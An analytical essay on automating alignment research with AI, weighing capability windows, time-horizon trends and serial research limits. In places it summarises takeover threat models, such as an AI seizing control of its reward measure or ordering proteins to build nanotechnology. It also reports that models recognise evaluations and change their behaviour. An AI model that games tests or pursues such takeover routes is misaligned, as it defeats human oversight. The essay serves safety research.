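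Leike thought that much of the rest could be broken up too. He told Filan that an AI can be useful without pursuing long-run goals. It could take on small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting what to try next. A really good answer to that would take only a few thousand tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A simple program could then string many such tasks together. He pointed to OpenAI's work on mathematics, where researchers found that training a model on people's judgements of each step in a proof worked much better than rewarding only a correct final answer.

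Carlsmith gives a reason to think AI systems would be safer if each worked on only one piece of alignment research. To scheme, an AI needs to understand its own situation, make plans and have goals that extend well into the future. Although alignment research as a whole has a long-term goal, a system working on one piece of it may not need one, and it may need to know little about the wider world to study the inner workings of a model.

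Filan saw a tension between small tasks and the ambition to automate 99.9 per cent of alignment research, because deciding what needs doing is itself a large part of the difficulty. The arithmetic is on his side. If the AI's share of the work costs people no time, then

increase in output = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do.

If people do 1 per cent of the work, output can rise up to a hundredfold, and if they do 0.1 per cent, up to a thousandfold. If choosing what to investigate takes 5 per cent of a researcher's time and people keep that job, output can rise at most twentyfold, however fast the AI does everything else. For a thousandfold rise, people could spend only two hours on every 2,000 hours of research (roughly one person's working year). Nobody can direct a year's research properly in two hours, so the AI would have to choose most of the directions.

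Leike accepted that this was part of the job. He proposed telling the AI about the broader goal in its instructions, without training it on whether a project succeeded years later. Instead, a person would judge whether each suggestion seemed a better direction than any they could have thought of.

This preserves the argument but creates two problems. People would have to recognise when a direction is better than their own, which brings back the weakness of human ratings. The small tasks may also combine to produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. A chain of short answers that carries a project forward for months is directed at some goal over those months, even if each answer considers only the next step. Developers would therefore have to test the complete system for dangerous behaviour, as well as the model that answers each question.

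Training on steps may also produce a weaker researcher. Leike said it was very unclear whether this would stay competitive with training on final results in the long run. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the same difficulty in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. If people evaluate what an AI proposes before it acts, they lose the benefit of anything it knows about the consequences that they don't. If they reward results instead, they risk an abrupt takeover, because the surest way to a high reward may be to seize control of whatever measures the results. In 2023 Christiano thought that judging proposals was still competitive in most areas, and that developers could plausibly get huge amounts of research from AI before takeover became a significant risk. Mowshowitz found it very hard to see how that could be true.

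Leike was willing to accept a weaker AI researcher because it would not have to compete in any market. That was a good argument in 2023, but it is worse now that OpenAI is building a single AI researcher for both alignment and capability, which the company has strong commercial reasons to make as capable as it can. Leike's case for a period when AI can help but is too weak to take over is therefore convincing for AI that does many well-defined tasks under human direction. For AI that does nearly all the work, the case depends on developers choosing to build a less capable system than they could.

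### Which end of the window comes first

Leike called the order in which AI acquires its skills an empirical question, and by late 2026 there was more evidence. AI had proved major theorems and broken into hardened test networks, but it was weaker at choosing research directions. OpenAI reported in September that people still set the company's research priorities, and in January Leike had said there was little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

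This pattern probably comes from how models are trained. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and an intruder gets into a network or doesn't. Training can use clear results like these, but the value of a research direction may not be apparent for years, and experts may disagree even then. This explanation fits Pachocki's observation that current training favours easily measured skills.

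The gap is good evidence for the critics' view. Breaking through security is one of the dangerous skills on Leike's own list, and AI has acquired it before the research judgement that near-total automation needs. The theorems are useful progress and partly support his example of the theorem prover. But if the system that proves theorems can also break into networks, it is not the harmless specialist he had in mind. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* had argued that AI would have to become skilled at alignment long before it became dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence, and so far that order has only partly held.

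Others expect the imbalance to extend to research as a whole. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* presents evidence that automated research is likely to speed up work on capabilities, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks, much more than work on alignment. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

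Taking over the world would require much more than breaking into a network. It might need years of planning against people who respond, with no chance to practise and no clear sign of progress. If AI is slow to learn research judgement because good training signals are scarce, it may be slow to learn this kind of strategy for the same reason. AI could then become capable of helping with alignment later, but also become capable of a takeover later.

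How reassuring this is depends on what a takeover would involve. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets onto the internet, orders proteins from commercial laboratories, and persuades or bribes someone to mix them without knowing who is asking. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. He offers this as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do. If so, a takeover would mostly require skill at molecular design and a little persuasion, and AI could become capable of it while still poor at directing research. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article thought such nanotechnology very unlikely soon after AI reached human level. They expected that a hostile AI would first need 10 to 50 years to build enough robots to replace the world economy, and would behave well in the meantime. In that case, AI would become able to take over much later.

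Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best people. One of his reasons is that an AI that escaped human control would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, AI will become useful for alignment research no later than it becomes dangerous, though it could become both at the same time. But an AI skilled at hacking and persuasion could do irreversible harm well before it needed to solve alignment for itself, and the evidence from 2026 makes an AI with that mix of skills easier to imagine.

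For simpler work, AI has already become useful before becoming able to take over. Claude was writing almost all of Anthropic's research code by the end of 2025, while people remained in control. Carlsmith would build on this by automating large amounts of experimental work, which he thinks could improve the methods for judging research and detecting scheming, and so make it safer to automate conceptual work later. The plan would then need each stage of automation to produce enough safety work for the next, rather than one AI that is a complete researcher and also too weak to take over. The last stage, in which AI chooses research directions, looks the least likely to be achievable with an AI that is too weak to take over.

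Stronger safeguards would make more room for that last stage. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help, for example by proving that important software is secure. How much this helps depends on whether defences improve faster than AI's ability to break them, and AI that is good at finding security holes can be used both to strengthen defences and to break them.

Developers will also find it easier to tell when an AI is becoming dangerous than when it is capable enough to help. They can test whether each new model gets into a protected network, but they have no comparable test of whether it chooses good directions for alignment research. Carlsmith worries that people may not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot. A company could therefore have clear evidence that its AI was becoming dangerous while its researchers still disagreed about whether it was useful for the hardest part of alignment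 research.

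## How long AI would stay near human level

If AI capability rises slowly, researchers can argue for a year about whether an AI is ready to help with alignment and still have time to use it. AI could pass through the roughly human-level range too fast for that in two ways. Capability could jump in one round of training, by far more than developers had reason to expect, or it could rise smoothly but at an accelerating rate as AI did more of the research that improves AI. There is little direct evidence that a jump is coming, but by late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

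### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* describes a jump he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to start generalising very well at some point, so that it becomes good at many things its developers never trained it to do, but he does not expect its alignment to carry over as far. An AI with false beliefs can learn when its predictions fail, but one with the wrong goals gets no such signal, because it can pursue them with great skill.

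His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it eventually produced people who can fly to the moon and who use contraception. Their abilities work far outside the conditions in which they evolved, but they do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

A sharp left turn would hurt the plan more than a short window would. The AI researcher would behave differently after the turn, but developers would still be relying on tests they ran before it.

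Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the rapid growth in human abilities had a special cause. People have always learned a great deal during their lives, but for most of prehistory nearly all of it died with them, because genes could pass on very little. Once people could teach one another, knowledge built up across generations. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar loss of learning to fix, because training changes a network directly, the network keeps what it learns, and today's models already learn from human culture through human writing.

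Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He gives more weight to the fact that humanity also developed science and technology with nobody more advanced to copy. People came up with ideas, kept the ones that worked and built on them. An AI that could do this by itself might learn a great deal that no human had taught it or checked.

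Pope's explanation considerably weakens the analogy with evolution, although it can't rule out a jump. Byrnes's concern still applies, and it is a problem for the plan because developers want an automated alignment researcher to discover things they don't know. But an AI that learns by itself need not improve in a single leap. Pope also accepted that AI could progress quickly, though his reason was that AI might contribute to AI research.

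### Why smooth progress can still be fast

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that AI progress is approximately continuous, meaning that gradual increases in inputs bring no large jumps in capability. Their example of a large jump is a single step from today's chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think developers would very likely meet a major problem they had not foreseen after a step like that. If progress is approximately continuous, developers can test their methods on each generation and need to prepare only for what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale.

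The assumption of approximate continuity concerns progress per unit of input, not per month. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs brings one step in capability. If inputs take two years to grow tenfold, that step takes two years, but if automated researchers add so much effort that inputs grow tenfold in a month, it takes a month. Progress is equally continuous in both cases. Approximate continuity rules out a sharp left turn, in which a single tenfold increase would bring ten steps, but it allows ten steps in ten months if inputs grow tenfold each month.

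It also leaves part of Soares's worry unanswered. Even if capability grows smoothly, alignment could fail at some point, for instance when an AI first becomes able to recognise nearly all of its developers' tests. Models may be approaching that ability. Apollo Research's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An ordinary improvement in capability could then abruptly reduce how far developers can trust their test results.

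### When AI does the research

Shah and colleagues base their belief in a possible runaway loop on models of economic growth. A simple version uses two quantities. A is the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get out of a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = k × Lᵃ × A⁻ᵇ.

Here k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, progress slows as A rises, because they have already found the easier improvements. Companies can keep up the pace by hiring more researchers.

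Now suppose that AI supplies the labour, so that L grows in proportion to A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ.

If a is larger than b, every improvement speeds up the next one. If the two are equal, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If a is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. If a exceeds b by 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 19 per cent less time. If b exceeds a by the same amount, the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer. Fully automated research therefore does not guarantee runaway progress, because that depends on the difference between the exponents a and b, which nobody has measured well.

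Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that AI which had fully automated its own research would have about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years into less than one. These are informed guesses, since the inputs are so uncertain. If progress were three times as fast as usual, a window that would otherwise last three years would last one, which just meets Cotra's requirement of at least six months or a year. If progress were ten times as fast, the window would last less than four months, well below that requirement.

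### What could slow the loop down

The formula leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Companies cannot copy chips as they copy software. Pistillo and colleagues quote leading AI researchers who estimate that a company employing all the most brilliant people in the world, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than companies do today.

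In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes for simplicity that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better software. Progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so ten times as much labour makes it about 3.2 times as fast. In the formula above, scarce computing power lowers a, making it less likely that a exceeds b. This limit eases somewhat as software becomes more efficient, because researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

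Steps that people still perform also slow the loop. Anthropic found that once AI was writing much more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck, and staff had far more new ideas than they could pursue. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, a five-hour session could finish in one hour.

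That figure makes the bottleneck less reassuring, because a company can remove it whenever it chooses. As AI does more of the work, automating the next human step saves more time, and a company in a race will want that time. Human review lengthens the period near human level only if developers keep it in place, which is one way of deliberately slowing down.

Leike told Filan in 2023 that large training runs usually take a few months, so developers could keep using an AI that had found a way to build a much better model while that model was being trained. He added that nobody knew how many easy efficiency gains were left. Training time alone would make the period near human level last a few months if it spanned one such run, or most of a year if it spanned three.

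But developers can also improve a model between large runs. Leike himself mentioned the systems that learned to play Go, Dota and StarCraft, some of which improved a lot from one week to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that interval, the length of software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete half the time rose from about five hours to about twelve, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Training time probably prevents AI from passing through the human-level range within days, but it could still do so within months.

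### How fast AI is improving

Cotra's figures for the two Claude models are time horizons, the most widely used measure of AI progress. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

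Time horizons have grown exponentially, and their doubling time has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimate, about 3.6 months (110 days). They found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR has added longer and harder tasks over time, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but they all suggest acceleration.

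METR has also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration AI is causing, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

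The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure might mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

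METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The public can't properly check this guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The estimate is still valuable because it comes from outsiders who saw far more than the public can. But the published evidence gives stronger support for the claim that progress has sped up than for the claim that AI explains most of the speedup.

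A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If software normally supplies half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double while computing power grows as before. If it supplies two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about two and a half to three, but widens the range to between two and three because the measurements are uncertain.

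She assumes that labour accounts for only half of what it takes to find better software, so she squares this range to get a four- to ninefold increase in the speed of labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so she raises her estimate for today to about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports may be too high. In March 2026, 130 of the company's research staff answered a poll, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

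Cotra says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing to compound. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Cotra's own calculation shows that the required speedup rises quickly. If AI has to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the pace of progress, it will have to speed them up far more than that to double the pace again.

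Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If developers can disagree with outside evaluators about whether they have passed a threshold, they may also be late to recognise that they have entered the window.

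### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction, with people supervising. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

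According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Having an AI rate its own share of the work is an obvious weakness, but the rise from under 1 per cent is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would still leave a large increase.

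In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. OpenAI says agent time had been below human time until June. In its November update, it reported a figure of 5.7, nearly double the August one. But the figure measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

Success rates vary much more between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI had also found in the summer that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote.

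Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the answer was better than the person's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent. In a separate set of 127 moments when people had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent.

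AI can double a company's rate of progress while its research judgement is still very uneven. Anthropic's explanation is that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is very good at. If this is right, AI can keep speeding up AI development for some time without being good at inventing things. Alignment research may depend more on new ideas, in which case capabilities would advance faster before AI was much help with the hardest part of alignment.

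### An estimate in months

Time horizons allow a rough estimate of how long the window might last. Suppose that it opens when AI can do research tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours), and closes when it can do tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). These limits are invented, because nobody knows where Carlsmith's sweet spot begins or ends on this scale. Going from 40 to 2,000 hours is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings:

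5.6 doublings × 3.6 months = about 20 months.

If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the first takes 3.6 months, the next 2.9, the next 2.3, and so on, and AI crosses the same range in about 13 months. In the feedback model, doublings shorten at this rate when *a* exceeds *b* by about 0.32, if time horizon doubles whenever software does.

Progress has not accelerated that much so far. The doubling time fell from about 135 days to about 110 over roughly a year, while time horizons doubled about three times. This is a reduction of about 7 per cent per doubling, and at that rate the crossing would take about 17 months. Each doubling would have to take about 23 per cent less time than the last for the crossing to take less than a year, and about 60 per cent less for it to take less than six months.

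If the window runs from 40 to 2,000 hours, it would probably last long enough by Cotra's standard. Progress after it could be very sudden. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, all future doublings, however many there are, take no more than 18 months in total. In this example, AI leaves the window after 13 months and, on paper, goes through every later doubling in the next five. In practice, shortages of chips or electricity would stop the process long before it got through them all.

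The date when AI enters the window, at a time horizon of 40 hours, is also uncertain. In November 2026, public models had a horizon of 27 hours, about two months short of that threshold, and the models that companies use internally may already have passed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the entry date by about four months but leave the time AI takes to cross the window much the same.

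For individual models, the uncertainty can be greater. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR's earlier task set had few long tasks. At the current pace, AI takes about 13 months to progress from the bottom of such a range to the top. A developer could not have used a measurement this imprecise to decide whether a model was inside the window.

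Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take a person a year are far longer than any METR has tested, and difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply before reaching that length.

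Even a precise time horizon would measure the wrong thing for much of alignment research, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizon also doesn't show when AI could overpower its safeguards.

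If AI's judgement keeps lagging behind its coding, AI may already be well into the roughly human-level range by the time it can help with the hardest research. Suppose it can help only once its software time horizon reaches 500 hours, and the range still ends at 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | From 40 to 2,000 hours | From 500 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 20 months | 7 months |
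| 7 per cent less time | 17 months | 5 months |
| 20 per cent less time | 13 months | 3 months |

Seven months would barely satisfy Cotra's requirement, and the two shorter periods would not. AI could therefore take more than a year to cross the whole range and still leave developers only a few months with a system that was good at choosing what to investigate.

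## How much alignment research fits into a short period

If AI stays at roughly human level for only a few months, human researchers will not finish much, and some would spend the whole time on one paper. The main reply is that AI would do most of the work, and far faster. In his interview with Filan, Leike put the rate at thousands of years of work every week. That may be achievable, but it would help less than it seems to if many research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

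### Researcher-years and serial depth

The amount of alignment research that AI can do in a given period is

total work = copies × speed × quality × share assigned to alignment × duration.

Speed and quality compare one copy of the AI with a competent human researcher, so both equal 1 if the AI is exactly human-level. Some research can't be divided among copies, because nobody can start one step before finishing another. The longest chain of dependent steps that fits into the period is

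serial depth = speed × duration.

Extra copies add to the total work but not to the serial depth.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 agents on alignment nonstop for three months, all at human speed and quality. Each agent works about 2,190 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so together the agents do about 3,300 researcher-years of work. But the longest series of steps they can complete in order is still 2,190 hours, or about 1.1 working years. If a project would take one person three years because each step depends on the last, the agents would not finish it.

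The same is true of Leike's week. About 12,000 copies working around the clock at human speed would do a thousand researcher-years of work in a week, but each copy would do only about a month's work.

Increasing the agents' speed therefore helps more than increasing their number. If the 3,000 agents worked ten times as fast as people, they would do about 33,000 researcher-years of work in the three months, with a serial depth of 11 years. Using 30,000 agents at human speed would produce the same total, but with a serial depth of 1.1 years.

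These figures assume that the agents never wait. If they waited for people 80 per cent of the time, as Claude sessions at Anthropic do, the 3,000 human-speed agents would do only 660 researcher-years of work, with a serial depth of about eleven working weeks.

Agents also have to wait for experiments, and a model does not train faster because the researcher studying it thinks faster. If *w* is the share of a human-speed researcher's time that goes on waiting for experiments, then

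overall speed = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ thinking speed).

If experiments take up half of a human researcher's time, an agent that thinks ten times as fast would do the same research only 1.8 times as fast. Even an agent that thought instantly would be just twice as fast.

| 3,000 agents for three months | Researcher-years of work | Serial depth in working years |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 3,300 | 1.1 |
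| Human speed, one agent in five working on alignment | 660 | 1.1 |
| Human speed, waiting for people 80 per cent of the time | 660 | 0.2 |
| Ten times human speed | 33,000 | 11 |
| Thinking ten times as fast, but with experiments taking half of a human-speed researcher's time | 6,000 | 2 |

More chips would help with only part of this. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra computing power lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but finishing a series of experiments sooner, when each depends on the last, takes something like faster chips.

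This may limit alignment research less than capability research, because Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power. He makes an important exception for the case where ordinary pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) turns out to produce models that scheme. Researchers might then have to test many different ways of pre-training, which would quickly take a lot of computing power, and each test would be slow.

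### Whether the hardest work is serial

Soares argued in 2022 that alignment will run short of serial research time, not total labour. In his hypothetical example, the problem needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so somehow completes the other 900 person-years.

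The 3,000 agents in the example would do more than three times the work Soares's problem needs, but at human speed they would not finish any of the four 25-year pieces. They would have to work about 23 times as fast as people to finish in three months, about ten times as fast to finish in seven months, and about three and a half times as fast to finish in 20 months.

Soares bases his view on the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He also says that fields tend to develop around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it. He thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models is easy to divide up, but developing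 a theory of how minds pursue goals is not.

He also says that leading alignment researchers do not "stack". Each new one with a strong vision tends to start a separate line of research instead of speeding up another's. He had tried several times to get such people to lead work in the same direction and failed.

The numbers in Soares's example are invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. His historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where long solitary work is unusually common. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, which is one reason technology can advance so quickly in wartime. Soares answers that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because researchers don't know even in principle what a solution would involve. That is a fair description of aligning superintelligence, but it is less true of the nearer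 task of aligning a roughly human-level researcher, for which Carlsmith cautiously expects experimental work to be mostly enough.

Some of the delays in Soares's history also apply only to people. A new generation of scientists takes decades to train, but Trammell notes that new copies of an AI can start with everything existing copies know, and can share code and results without years of education. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If a field is stuck because everyone thinks about the problem the same way, thousands of identical researchers may stay stuck too. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, but calls their current lack of variety a severe limitation.

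In a short period, theoretical work has the advantage that it involves little waiting for experiments, so it gains almost the full benefit of faster thinking. By late 2026 AI had proved major theorems on which mathematicians had spent decades, so a problem that takes people a long time doesn't necessarily take AI a long time. But those problems came with an exact statement and a way to check the proof. Soares considers the most serial work to be finding the concepts needed to state the problem exactly.

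Capability research may also have long chains of dependent steps. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which no number of engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. The usual models of runaway AI progress allow for diminishing returns from extra researchers, but he argues that they wrongly assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. How much progress accelerates then depends largely on how quickly developers get better at dividing and coordinating research. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration is weaker and may not continue indefinitely.

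Trammell says researchers have barely studied this, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem to see when they start duplicating one another's work. Such a limit would lengthen the window, because AI would take longer to cross it, but it would help alignment only if capability research is at least as serial as alignment research. Anthropic describes improving its models mostly by making something bigger and fixing what breaks, which does not suggest that capability research is often delayed by the need for a new theory.

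Soares is right that a large number of researcher-years does not by itself answer the objection from speed, but he gives much weaker support for the claim that alignment needs decades of serial work. Even a few years of serial work would be hard to fit into several months, unless AI thinks much faster than people.

Practical safety work also has to be done in a certain order. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, gives the example of testing whether a model is aligned. If the model can recognise a test and behave well because of it, developers need a way to measure or prevent this before they can learn much from the results. The post also lists work that AI would speed up very little. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, and so can changing how a company behaves. Training a large model with a new safety method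 may have to wait until managers agree to allocate the chips.

### Late skills and a small share

The amount of alignment work also depends on when AI becomes good at it and how much of the available AI labor goes to it. Carlsmith worries about both. He thinks that during very rapid progress, developers may concentrate on automating capability research and leave other sciences until late. They may also train AI on tasks with clear numerical scores until it is capable enough to do work that is hard to judge, instead of training it for that work directly. By then much of the time for alignment research could be gone, and the AI would be more powerful and perhaps more likely to scheme.

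Several ordinary shortages could make this worse. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI usually becomes good at a task only after people do a lot of tedious work to adapt it. A company might also have a capable AI alignment researcher but give it too little computing power, staff time or attention from leaders. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which suggests this risk is serious. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to these problems and that developers simply have to put in the effort and make the time.

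Leike told Filan that one reason for optimism is that far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller group gains more. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about the same time, put the numbers at perhaps 100,000 capability researchers in machine learning and 300 alignment researchers.

Whether Leike is right depends on what "equally" means. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, capability research still gets more than 300 times as much labour as alignment. If each field receives 100,000 agents that are as productive as people, alignment goes from 300 workers to 100,300 and capability research from 100,000 to 200,000, so the ratio falls to about two to one. Leike's argument works if developers divide AI labour roughly evenly, but not if they divide it in proportion to their existing staff.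 A company racing its competitors has little commercial reason to divide it evenly.

Preparation could partly make up for a short period. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that AI will be able to do much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before it can help much with identifying threats. It recommends that developers automate each kind of work as soon as they can, and that they build procedures that can use a new model on the day it is ready. It also suggests that some researchers write proposals for AI to carry out later, which suits research that many agents can do in parallel better than research that must be done in sequence. Three months would then contain more useful work, because the agents would not spend the first month waiting for instructions.

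### Nine agents and one score

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how much AI can compress alignment research in practice. In the April one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Ideally, the student learns what the teacher is trying to convey without copying its mistakes. The score is

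performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (ideal result − teacher's result).

The ideal result is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it matches the ideal result.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then tried the task. Each had an isolated workspace, but could read the others' findings on a shared forum and send its attempts to a server for scoring. The agents chose their own experiments. Within five days and 800 combined hours of work, they recovered 97 per cent of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

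That result is remarkable, though the comparison is not quite fair to the human researchers. At eight hours a day, the two of them would have worked about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. But agents are cheap enough for a company to afford the extra hours. At the same price of about $22 an hour, including the cost of training the models, 3,000 agents would cost about $145 million for three months.

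The problem also needed little serial depth. The nine agents averaged about 90 hours each, or just over two working weeks, and every training run took less than two hours. An agent could therefore learn from dozens of attempts in a few days.

The methods transferred unevenly to other problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on code, about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

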